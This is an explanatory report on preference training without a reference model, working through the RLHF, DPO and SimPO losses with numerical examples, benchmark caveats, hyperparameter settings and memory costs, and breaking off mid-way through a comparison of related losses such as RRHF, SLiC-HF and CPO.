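# SimPO and preference training without a reference model for small language models

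## Learning from preference pairs: RLHF, DPO and the reference model

SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) is a method for training a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one labelled better and one worse. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) proposed it in *SimPO* as a lighter alternative to direct preference optimization (DPO), which is a simplification of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF fits a separate reward model to score answers and keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, to limit how far training moves the model from its starting point. DPO removes the reward model but keeps the reference model. SimPO uses neither, and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token under the model being trained.

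Removing a model from the training process frees memory. In a 16-bit format, a frozen copy of a model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) takes about 6 gigabytes. A copy being trained takes several times as much, because training also requires storing a gradient and the optimiser's running averages for each parameter. The saving therefore appeals to people who train small models on modest hardware. The field has no agreed size limit for "small", so this report uses the term for language models with at most about 3 billion parameters. Meng and colleagues developed SimPO on larger models, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and this report always gives the size of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, trained three Pythia models, of which those with 1 and 2.8 billion parameters count as small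 and the one with 6.9 billion does not.

### Answers, probabilities and preference pairs

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens, each conditional on everything before it, gives the probability of the whole answer y. It is easier to add logarithms:

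log π(y|x) = log π(y₁|x) + log π(y₂|x, y₁) + log π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) + …

The symbol π stands for the model as a probability distribution over answers, and the model in training is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, its probability is 0.1, its log-probability is −2.30, and its average log-probability is −0.77 nats per token (a nat is the unit of the natural logarithm). An answer of 300 tokens with the same average would have a log-probability of about −230. Longer answers get lower totals even when their tokens are just as predictable on average.

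A model fresh from pre-training continues text but follows instructions poorly. The usual remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people or a stronger model write example answers and training raises the log-probability of those answers. This amounts to minimising the KL divergence between the writers' distribution of answers and the model's (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*). This divergence is the average, over answers drawn from the writers' distribution, of the log of the writers' probability divided by the model's. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different.

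SFT supplies only answers to imitate, while a preference pair also includes one to avoid. Each pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer y_w (w for "winner") and a rejected answer y_l. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student wants to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen answer suggests a polite apology with a reason and a new date, while the rejected one tells the student to blame a busy schedule and let the professor deal with it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, says such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert answers.

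To learn from pairs, one needs a rule that links scores to choices. Nearly all the methods in this field use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer a reward r and sets the probability that the chosen answer beats the rejected one to

p(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two answers have rewards of 2 and 1, the higher-reward answer is preferred with probability σ(1), or about 0.73. If the gap is 3, the probability rises to about 0.95. Adding 100 to both rewards doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the gap. The derivation of DPO relies on this property.

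The model also puts all answers on a single scale, so it can't represent cyclic preferences. Zeng and colleagues show how easily a mixed group of labellers can produce them. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each person is consistent, but two thirds of the group prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of rewards can reproduce these majority preferences.

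### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the form of RLHF that later work treats as standard. The team started with SFT on about 13,000 prompts. Labellers then ranked the model's outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and the team fitted a reward model to these rankings.

A reward model is typically a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that turns its final internal state into a single number. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), the negative log-probability of the labellers' choices under Bradley-Terry. This loss is 0.31 for the pair with rewards 2 and 1, and would be 0.69 if the rewards were equal.

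The reinforcement learning itself is a loop. The policy generates answers to a batch of prompts (Ouyang and colleagues had about 31,000, with no human labels), the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The next batch comes from the updated policy. Over the whole loop, training seeks the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

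where E is the average over prompts and over answers sampled from π, π_ref is the reference model, usually the frozen SFT model, and β sets the price of moving away from it.

The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those it was trained on. A policy that moves far from them can produce low-quality text that scores highly, a failure known as over-optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety, since without it the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. In practice, programmers subtract β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) from the reward of each sampled answer. If an answer scores 2, the policy's log-probability for it exceeds the reference model's by 5 nats, and β is 0.1, the update uses a reward of 1.5.

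Ouyang and colleagues updated the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO). In PPO, another network, the critic, predicts the expected reward at each token, and the difference between the actual outcome and this prediction is called the advantage. PPO also clips its updates, so once the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one leaves a narrow band around 1, pushing it further brings no gain. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) count up to four models that PPO must hold in memory at once: the policy, the critic, the reference model and the reward model. The critic is usually about as large as the policy.

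Ahmadian and colleagues argue that language models do not need much of this apparatus. PPO was developed for settings where training starts from random behaviour and updates can change the policy drastically, whereas an SFT model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens. In their runs, clipping took effect less than 5% of the time. They recommend REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which needs no critic. It samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the average of the others. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), also samples a group of answers, but subtracts the mean reward of the whole group and divides by its standard deviation. If four answers earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, RLOO gives the good answers an advantage of 2/3 and the bad ones −2/3, while GRPO gives them 1 and −1. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping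 and puts the KL penalty directly in the loss. Where a program can check answers, as in mathematics, it can replace the reward model as well.

The best-known early result of RLHF was encouraging for small models. In 2022, labellers preferred the outputs of Ouyang and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. GPT-3 had received neither SFT nor RLHF, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the two rather than the effect of RLHF alone.

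### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues observed that the objective above has an exact solution. For any reward function r, the best policy is

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

It takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards answers with high reward, more sharply when β is small. The normaliser Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Computing it would require a sum over every possible answer, so the formula is useless as a recipe for writing text. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward, however, gives

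r(x, y) = β · log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x).

Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a pair share the same prompt, hence the same Z(x), and the awkward term cancels. Putting the policy in training, π, in place of π_r leaves a loss that a computer can evaluate on a preference pair directly:

L_DPO = −log σ( β · log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β · log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ).

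DPO's implicit reward, β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), measures how much more probable an answer has become since the start of training. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −20 and the rejected one −15, and the policy has moved to −19 and −16. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are r_w = 0.1 for the chosen answer and r_l = −0.1 for the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry probability is then 0.55, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.60. Each training step raises the chosen answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's, with a weight of σ(r_l − r_w), here 0.45, that shrinks as r_w rises relative to r_l. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model's text degenerate.

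In the same example, the policy still makes the rejected answer about 20 times as probable as the chosen one (log-probabilities of −16 and −19). DPO scores each answer by how much its probability has changed relative to the reference model, so it can rank the chosen answer higher even when the policy still assigns the rejected answer a higher probability.

DPO needs no reward model, critic or sampling during training. A standard run still holds two models in memory, the policy and the reference model, because the loss contains π_ref, although Zeng and colleagues write that only the policy stays in memory. Since the pairs do not change during training, a programmer can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once, store them and unload the model. The reference model must still process the whole dataset.

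The usual arrangement for each method is as follows.

| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Source of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | policy, critic | reference model, reward model | the current policy |
| RLOO, GRPO | policy | reference model, reward model | the current policy |
| DPO | policy | reference model | a fixed set of pairs |
| SimPO | policy | none | a fixed set of pairs |

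Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to save memory with any of these methods, freezes the original weights and trains only small matrices added to them. Switching off these matrices restores the starting model.

### Offline and on-policy data

The last column of the table shows whether a method trains offline or online, which is separate from how many models it uses. Training is offline when the answers come from a fixed dataset, and online, or on-policy, when the current policy generates them during training. An offline method learns nothing about answers that aren't in its dataset.

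A toy case in Zeng and colleagues shows the danger. The reference model produces answers A and B with equal probability and never produces C, and the dataset says only that A beats B. DPO's loss falls as the probability of B goes to zero, regardless of where that probability goes. A policy that moves some of it to C, which appears nowhere in the dataset, reaches the same minimum. This cannot happen under RLHF, because the KL penalty becomes infinite as soon as the policy gives any probability to an answer that the reference model never produces. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) states the general result. Offline methods such as DPO are sure to reach the best policy only if the data cover the answers that any policy might give, whereas for online reinforcement learning it is enough that the data cover the best policy's answers.

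*DeepSeekMath* isolates the effect of sampling from the current policy in an experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Both runs fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers, but one used answers from the starting model and the other used answers from the current policy. The two runs performed about equally well early on, when the current policy had hardly diverged from the starting model, but the on-policy run later did clearly better.

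Comparisons between complete methods are harder to interpret because they change both the loss and the data. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or outperformed PPO on summarisation and dialogue with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Zeng and colleagues cite a later dialogue test in which GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied.

Much work with DPO and SimPO builds preference pairs from the starting model's own answers before training begins. In Meng and colleagues' Instruct setting, the starting model writes five answers to each prompt, a separate scoring model ranks them, and the best and worst become the pair. The data resemble what the policy would write at the start of training, but less so as the policy changes. This method again requires a scoring model, though only to build the dataset.

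### How studies measure the result

AlpacaEval 2 consists of 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo and the model under test both answer each one, and GPT-4 Turbo then judges which answer is better. The model's score is its win rate. Language models used as judges tend to favor longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% when it was told to be concise to 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. To correct for this, the paper fits a logistic regression that predicts the verdicts from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. It then sets the length term to zero and recomputes the win rate. With the same prompts, the length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

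Arena-Hard uses 500 harder prompts, many of them technical. Li, Chiang and colleagues selected them from 200,000 prompts that users had typed into Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models (*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, 2024). The judge compares each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 and sees each pair in both orders. Meng and colleagues used version 0.1 and reported win rates without correcting for length. Version 2.0 adds 250 creative-writing prompts, according to *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

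Both benchmarks are imprecise, especially for small models. In results collected in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025), Gemma-2-2B beats Llama-3.1-8B on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, 30.0 to 24.4, but loses to it on Arena-Hard, 18.9 to 28.7. With GPT-4o as judge, the same paper had to discard more than half of the comparisons on each set of prompts because the verdict changed when the two answers swapped places. Old scores are also becoming hard to reproduce because companies update and retire the closed models that serve as judges, as Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) note in *JudgeArena*. Differences within one study, with one judge, are therefore more reliable than differences between studies.

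GSM8K, a collection of grade-school arithmetic word problems, needs no judge because each problem has one numerical answer. The score is the share of problems a model gets right. This makes it a natural test for reinforcement learning with a checkable reward. In 2024, GRPO raised the score of the 7-billion-parameter model in *DeepSeekMath* from 82.9% to 88.2%. Scores depend heavily on earlier training. In the same paper, a general model with 1.3 billion parameters solved 2.9% of the problems, and 20.5% after further pre-training on mathematical text.

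Reward accuracy takes the least compute to measure because the model doesn't have to generate any text. It is the share of held-out preference pairs in which the chosen answer has a higher implicit reward than the rejected one; guessing would give 50%. The result depends on how the reward is defined. In the DPO example above, the chosen answer has a log-probability of −19 and the rejected one −16. This pair counts as correct under DPO's log-ratio, but as an error under SimPO's average log-probability if the two answers are equally long. High reward accuracy shows that the model can rank supplied answers, but not that it can write good ones.

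## The SimPO loss: average log-probability and a target margin

Meng and colleagues turned the DPO loss into the SimPO loss by dropping the reference model, dividing each answer's log-probability by its length, and subtracting a fixed margin from the difference between the two rewards.

### Correct rewards, wrong likelihoods

In the DPO example above, the implicit reward ranked the two answers correctly, but the policy still gave the rejected answer the higher log-probability (−16 against −19). This is common. Meng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with DPO on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 60,000 preference pairs, then ranked the answers in each training pair by DPO's implicit reward and by the policy's average log-probability. The reward was higher for the chosen answer in about 44,200 pairs, but in 21,200 of these (48%) the average log-probability was higher for the rejected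 answer. Across the whole dataset, the average log-probability ranked 51% of pairs correctly, barely better than chance.

After training, the model generates text from its own token probabilities, without the reference model, so Meng and colleagues argue that training should act on those probabilities directly. They describe generation as guided approximately by the average log-probability of the answer. This description fits beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and often ranks them by this average, better than it fits ordinary sampling. For AlpacaEval 2, the team sampled answers token by token, which produces probable answers more often but does not search for the answer with the highest average.

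DPO's theory allows this disagreement. Its optimal policy only adjusts the reference model's probabilities, so a rejected answer that started out far more probable than the chosen one can remain more probable even at the optimum. The 48% figure therefore doesn't prove that DPO failed on those pairs. SimPO removes the disagreement by definition, because its reward is the average log-probability multiplied by a constant. The case for SimPO depends on whether models write better answers after training on this reward.

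### From the sum to the average

The simplest reward without a reference model would be the answer's total log-probability, but every extra token lowers that total. For example, a chosen answer with 20 tokens might have a total of −30, and a rejected answer with 40 tokens a total of −52. The chosen answer's total is 22 nats higher, largely because the answer is shorter. But the policy assigns a higher probability per token to the rejected answer, which averages −1.3 per token compared with −1.5 for the chosen one. These averages correspond to typical token probabilities of 27% and 22%.

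Training on sums would teach the policy little from this pair because the gap already looks large. With β = 0.1, a Bradley-Terry loss on the sums would give the pair a weight of only σ(−2.2), or 0.10. If the labels were swapped, so that the 40-token answer was the better one, the policy would have to raise that answer's average from −1.3 to −0.75 just to tie with a 20-token answer at −30. Pairs like this push the policy to make long text extremely predictable, which it can easily do by repeating itself. Meng and colleagues found long, repetitive output when they trained on sums.

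SimPO's reward is the average instead:

r(x, y) = (β/|y|) · log π(y|x),

where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer and β is a scaling constant. The average was already a common way to compare texts of different lengths, both in beam search and in multiple-choice tests of language models.

Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between an answer's length and its average log-probability on held-out data after training with each reward. A value of 1 would mean that longer answers always have higher averages. The correlation was 0.82 when the reward was the summed log-probability, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. DPO falls in between because its reward subtracts the reference model's log-probability, which also drops as answers get longer, so part of the length effect cancels. SimPO's correlation was similar to that of the SFT model before preference training, so averaging seems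 to add little length bias, though some remains from the starting model.

Despite the low correlation, SimPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were 26% longer than DPO's for the Mistral-7B model that began as a base model, 21% longer for the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, and 13% longer for the Llama-3-8B base model. They were 3% shorter for the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B. Meng and colleagues say that SimPO's length-controlled win rates consistently exceed its raw ones, and cite this as better evidence that it does not exploit length. This is true in three of the four settings, but for the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B the raw rate is higher, at 34.8% against 32.1%.

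### The margin and the complete loss

Putting the new reward into the Bradley-Terry model and subtracting a target margin γ gives the SimPO loss for one pair:

L_SimPO = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π(y_l|x) − γ ).

The SimPO loss is −log σ(β · gap − γ), where the gap is the chosen answer's average log-probability minus the rejected answer's. In the example, the gap is −1.5 − (−1.3) = −0.2 nats per token. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the chosen answer's reward is −3.0 and the rejected answer's is −2.6, so the expression inside σ is −0.4 − 1 = −1.4 and the loss is 1.62. Without the margin, the loss would be 0.91.

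The margin γ pushes the chosen answer's reward to exceed the rejected answer's by a set amount, rather than just be higher. With γ = 1, the loss is 1.31 when the two rewards are equal, compared with 0.69 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, and it falls to 0.69 only when the chosen answer's reward is ahead by γ. The idea comes from classification, where training for a wide margin between classes often improves accuracy on new data.

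Meng and colleagues point out that the margin, γ, is the "home advantage" term in Bradley-Terry models of sport. In sport, however, the home side is known before the match, whereas SimPO subtracts the margin from the reward of whichever answer the labeller preferred. With γ = 1 and equal rewards, the formula gives the chosen answer a 27% chance of winning, and would have given the other answer 27% as well had the labeller preferred it. These add up to 54% rather than 100%, so the formula is no longer a probability model of labellers' choices, and the margin is better understood as a training device.

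DPO has a margin too, though its formula doesn't show it. Meng and colleagues rearrange the DPO loss as

L_DPO = −log σ( β · log π(y_w|x) − β · log π(y_l|x) − γ_ref ),

where γ_ref = β · log π_ref(y_w|x) − β · log π_ref(y_l|x). In the earlier DPO example, the reference model's log-probabilities were −20 for the chosen answer and −15 for the rejected one. With β = 0.1, γ_ref is −0.5, so DPO starts this pair with a handicap in the chosen answer's favour. A pair whose chosen answer the reference model already prefers gets a positive margin. SimPO replaces these individual margins with one constant for the whole dataset. As a result, it expects the same lead from a pair that differs by one wrong digit as from a pair of entirely different essays.

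### The gradient

The gradient shows what a training step does with the loss. For one pair it is

∇L_SimPO = −β · s · ( ∇log π(y_w|x)/|y_w| − ∇log π(y_l|x)/|y_l| ), with s = σ(γ − β · gap).

The symbol ∇ stands for the derivatives with respect to all the model's parameters. The optimiser moves the parameters against the gradient, which raises the chosen answer's average log-probability and lowers the rejected answer's. The weight s, which lies between 0 and 1, scales the pair's contribution to the gradient. In the example, s is σ(1 + 0.4) = σ(1.4), or 0.80.

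DPO also weights its pairs, but at the first step the policy and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. SimPO's weights differ from the start, because the starting model already assigns different average log-probabilities to the two answers. The pairs it ranks most wrongly get the largest weights, so training focuses on the policy's mistakes, but equally on mislabelled pairs.

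Dividing by length changes how the push spreads over an answer. In the example, each of the 20 chosen tokens receives a push of 2 × 0.80/20 = 0.08 and each of the 40 rejected tokens receives 0.04, so both answers receive 1.6 in total. Under DPO with β = 0.1 and a weight of 0.5, every token would receive 0.05, so the short answer would receive 1 in total and the long one 2. Meng and colleagues link this to earlier findings that long answers can dominate DPO training. A drawback of SimPO is that a faulty sentence in a long rejected answer receives a smaller push than the same sentence in a short one.

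The gradient is also multiplied by β. This constant factor has little effect because Meng and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. The settings matter mainly because they change s, and therefore which pairs still affect training and for how long.

### What β and γ control

The weight falls to 0.5 when the gap reaches γ/β. This ratio is the target gap in nats per token, which makes it easier to interpret than γ itself. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the target is 0.5, which means a typical token of the chosen answer is e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as probable as a typical token of the rejected one. The loss keeps widening the gap beyond the target, but the weight continues to shrink.

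The force fades faster when β is larger. The weight drops from 0.9 to 0.1 as the gap grows by 4.4/β nats per token, which is 44 nats at β = 0.1, 2.2 at β = 2 and 0.44 at β = 10. The following weights illustrate the difference.

| Gap (nats per token) | β = 2, γ = 1 | β = 10, γ = 3 | β = 0.1, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
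| 1 | 0.27 | 0.001 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.05 | below 0.001 | 0.57 |

At β = 10, the loss gives a large weight to pairs below the target gap of 0.3, and the weight soon drops to almost zero above it. At β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, the weight hardly changes. The target gap is 5 nats per token, which would make a typical chosen token about 150 times as probable as a typical rejected one. If the chosen tokens had a typical probability of 22%, the rejected tokens would have to fall to 0.15%. When the gap has reached 1, the weight is still 0.60, nearly its initial value. How far the policy moves therefore depends on the learning rate and the number of steps rather than on the loss.

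A β of 0.1 is ordinary for DPO because DPO multiplies β by a sum over tokens. For two answers of 200 tokens each, multiplying the sum by 0.1 is the same as multiplying the average, which SimPO uses, by 20. The values that Meng and colleagues tried for DPO, from 0.01 to 0.1, would correspond to 2 to 20 at this length. Copying β from a DPO run into a SimPO run without rescaling it makes the preference signal far weaker than intended.

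### Settings in the paper and in software

Meng and colleagues tuned the hyperparameters separately for each starting model. In their Base settings, they applied SFT to a pre-trained model and then trained it on UltraFeedback's existing answers. In the Instruct settings, they started from a released chat model and built pairs from its own answers. All runs used batches of 128 pairs and one pass through the data.

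| Setting | β | γ | γ/β | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct, new labels | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The target gap varies almost sevenfold, from 0.12 to 0.80, even between two versions of Mistral-7B. A value that suits one model and dataset is therefore only a starting point for another. The table includes no small language models. The paper gives no rule for choosing the margin and lists automatic selection of γ as future work.

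The effect of β is also hard to isolate in the last row, because the team both raised β from 2.5 to 10 and replaced the scoring model that ranks the answers with a stronger one, ArmoRM. SimPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 44.7% to 53.7%. DPO gained nearly as much from the new labels, from 40.3% to 48.2%, so better data probably explains most of the rise. Meng and colleagues report that a β of about 10 works better in some settings, including Llama-3-8B Instruct, whereas 2 did better than 10 on Mistral-7B Base.

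Anyone who trains with standard software also has to check its default settings. In the December 2024 version of TRL, Hugging Face's library for preference training, SimPO is an option within the trainer for contrastive preference optimization (CPO), a related loss that uses summed log-probabilities. The *CPO Trainer* documentation gives defaults of β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, the flat case in the table of weights. It also describes β as controlling how far the policy departs from the reference model, although SimPO has none. Some published comparisons with reinforcement learning also used β = 0.1.

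The same trainer adds an SFT term on the chosen answers, with a default weight of 1, so a user who only selects the SimPO loss gets this mixture rather than SimPO as published. Hugging Face recommends the mixture for more stable training and better performance, and tells users to set the weight to zero for the original method. In the one test that Meng and colleagues report, on Llama-3-8B Instruct with the new labels, adding an SFT term cut the length-controlled win rate from 53.7% to 41.4% but helped on arithmetic.

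An August 2026 version of Hugging Face's *Paper Index* lists a configuration much closer to the original, with β = 2.5, γ = 1.375, no SFT term, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and one pass through the data. PyTorch's *SimPOLoss* documentation, for torchtune, gives defaults of β = 2 and γ = 0.5, which make the target gap 0.25. Two papers can therefore both report "SimPO with default settings" while their target gaps differ by a factor of 20. SimPO results are hard to interpret unless the paper states β, γ and the weight of any SFT term.

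### Removing one part at a time

Meng and colleagues tested the two parts of the loss by removing them from SimPO, and later by adding them to DPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 (AE2) and win rates on Arena-Hard (AH) for Mistral-7B, in per cent.

| Training | Base, AE2 | Base, AH | Instruct, AE2 | Instruct, AH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4 | 1.3 | 17.1 | 12.6 |
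| SimPO | 21.5 | 16.6 | 32.1 | 21.0 |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9 | 9.4 | 19.1 | 16.3 |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8 | 11.7 | 30.9 | 20.5 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 10.4 | 26.8 | 16.3 |
| DPO with length normalisation | 21.0 | 15.2 | 21.7 | 15.6 |
| DPO with a margin | 15.2 | 10.3 | 23.0 | 14.7 |

Length normalisation matters most. Without it, SimPO loses 9.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 in the Base setting and 13 in the Instruct setting, and falls below DPO in both. In the Base setting, answers also become 26% longer on AlpacaEval 2 and 22% longer on Arena-Hard. In the Instruct setting, they become 26% longer on Arena-Hard but 6% shorter on AlpacaEval 2, so length alone can't explain the loss of quality there. Part of the drop may depend on β. With β = 2, a summed gap of 22 nats gives a weight of practically zero, so a fair test of the sum would need a much smaller β.

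The margin has a clear effect only in the Base setting, where removing it (γ = 0) lowers the score by 4.7 points. In the Instruct setting, removing it lowers the score by 1.2 points, less than the benchmark's standard deviation of about 1.4. This may be because the best γ in the settings table was 1.6 for the Base model and only 0.3 for the Instruct model, so removing the margin was a much smaller change for the Instruct model.

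The DPO variants help separate the effect of length normalisation from that of dropping the reference model. In the Base setting, dividing DPO's log-ratios by length raises its score from 15.1 to 21.0, almost level with SimPO, even though this variant keeps the reference model and has no γ. Most of SimPO's lead over DPO on that measure therefore seems to come from length normalisation. SimPO's lead over the length-normalised variant is somewhat larger on Arena-Hard, at 1.4 points.

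The Instruct setting gives the opposite result. Length normalisation lowers DPO's score by 5.1 points, and SimPO leads the normalised version by more than 10 points. Meng and colleagues explain that the Base setting's data have a strong length bias, while the Instruct setting's chosen and rejected answers are about equally long. That would explain why normalisation didn't help, but not why it lowered the score. The scale of β may again play a part, since a log-ratio averaged over tokens is much smaller than a summed one. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* now offers length-normalised DPO as an option and credits the idea to Meng and colleagues, so anyone with a length-biased dataset can test normalisation without giving up the reference model.

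Adding a constant margin to DPO brought no gain in either setting. Meng and colleagues attribute this to DPO's reference model, which already provides a margin for each pair.

### Raising the margin too far

To find out how large a margin is useful, Meng and colleagues trained the Mistral-7B Base model with values of γ from 0 to 2.4. As γ increased, reward accuracy on held-out pairs rose throughout, but only from about 71% to 74%, while the length-controlled win rate rose at first and then fell. Beyond a certain point, a larger margin made the policy better at ranking supplied answers but worse at writing its own.

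In the same experiment, as γ increased, the reward differences between chosen and rejected answers spread out and the chosen answers' average log-probability fell. This can happen because the loss depends only on the difference between the two averages. In the worked example, the chosen answer could drop from −1.5 to −2.5 while the rejected one drops from −1.3 to −3.3. The difference would rise from −0.2 to 0.8 and the loss would fall from 1.62 to 0.44, even though the better answer had become less probable. The probability lost by both answers goes to text outside the pair. Meng and colleagues suspect a trade-off between separating the pairs and keeping the policy's probabilities well calibrated, but did not test it.

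SimPO also had higher held-out reward accuracy than DPO on both versions of Mistral-7B. Each method used its own reward, so this means SimPO's average log-probability agreed with the labels more often than DPO's log-ratio did.

### Run time and memory

Meng and colleagues measured DPO and SimPO training in the Llama-3-8B Base setting on eight H100 GPUs. DPO took 73 minutes and used a peak of 77 gigabytes of memory per GPU. SimPO took 60 minutes and used a peak of 69 gigabytes, which is about 18% less time and 10% less memory.

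The savings aren't larger because DPO runs the reference model but doesn't train it. A training step needs a forward pass, which computes the answer's log-probability, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient and takes roughly twice as much work. DPO adds one forward pass through the reference model, which raises the total from the equivalent of three forward passes to four. Removing it could save at most about 25% of the time, and less when other operations take time as well. A common 16-bit set-up needs about 16 bytes of memory for each trained parameter and 2 for each frozen one. For a model with 1 billion parameters, dropping the reference model therefore saves about 2 gigabytes out of 18, or 11%, before counting the intermediate results that both methods must store.

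SimPO uses less memory than DPO as people usually run it. Meng and colleagues note that DPO can match SimPO's memory use if the programmer runs the reference model's passes separately from training, though they say this isn't standard practice. Hugging Face provides a setting for this, but it doesn't work with streamed datasets or with Liger Kernel, a set of optimised routines that reduces memory use by 60%, according to Hugging Face's documentation. A DPO user with little memory may have to choose between the setting and Liger Kernel, which may well save more.

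Computing the reference log-probabilities in advance saves time over several runs, though not in a single pass through the data. The values don't depend on β or the learning rate, so a programmer can reuse them while searching for good settings.

With LoRA, SimPO's memory advantage over DPO shrinks further. DPO can use the frozen original weights as its reference model, so it needs no second copy, and SimPO's remaining advantage is mostly that it skips the reference model's forward pass.

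These savings are also small beside the compute needed for tuning. In the timed setting, one SimPO run takes 8 H100-hours and one DPO run takes 9.7. The larger Gemma-2-9B run took 16 H100-hours for 50,000 pairs, according to Meng and colleagues' conference slides. For SimPO, the paper lists two values of β, six of γ and four learning rates, so trying every combination would take 48 runs. DPO has no γ, so trying its three values of β with the same learning rates would take 12. At the measured speeds, the full search would take 384 H100-hours for SimPO and about 117 for DPO. SimPO uses less compute per run, but it saves compute overall only if few values of γ are tried.

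## Other losses without a reference model, and how they rank

Several preference losses dropped the reference model before SimPO. RRHF and SLiC-HF appeared in 2023, and CPO and ORPO appeared in 2024, a few months before SimPO. All four add the SFT loss on the chosen answer to keep the policy producing sensible text. SimPO and most of the later losses that modify it have no such term.

In the formulas below, S is an answer's summed log-probability, ℓ is its average log-probability per token, and p = e^ℓ is the typical probability of one of its tokens. The example is the pair from the previous section, in which the chosen answer has 20 tokens, with S_w = −30 and ℓ_w = −1.5, and the rejected answer has 40 tokens, with S_l = −52 and ℓ_l = −1.3.

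### Four losses with an imitation term

RRHF, short for "rank responses to align language models with human feedback", has the loss

L_RRHF = max(0, ℓ_l − ℓ_w) − λ · log π(y_w|x).

The first part is a ranking loss, which is positive only while the rejected answer has the higher average. Here it equals 0.2. It pushes equally hard whether the ranking is slightly or badly wrong, and it stops as soon as the two averages are equal, so RRHF has no margin. The second part is the imitation term, with weight λ. RRHF scored answers by average log-probability a year before SimPO, although *AlphaPO* (Gupta, Tang and colleagues, 2025) credits the idea to ORPO. SimPO replaced the ranking loss with a smooth Bradley-Terry loss that has a scale and a margin, and removed the imitation term.

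SLiC-HF (sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback) uses sums and a margin δ:

L_SLiC-HF = max(0, δ − S_w + S_l) − λ · log π(y_w|x).

With δ = 1, the ranking part of the pair's loss is max(0, 1 + 30 − 52) = 0, even though the policy assigns the rejected answer a higher average probability per token. With the labels swapped, the ranking part would be 23. This is the same length bias that SimPO avoids by averaging.

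CPO (contrastive preference optimization) also uses sums, but in a Bradley-Terry loss:

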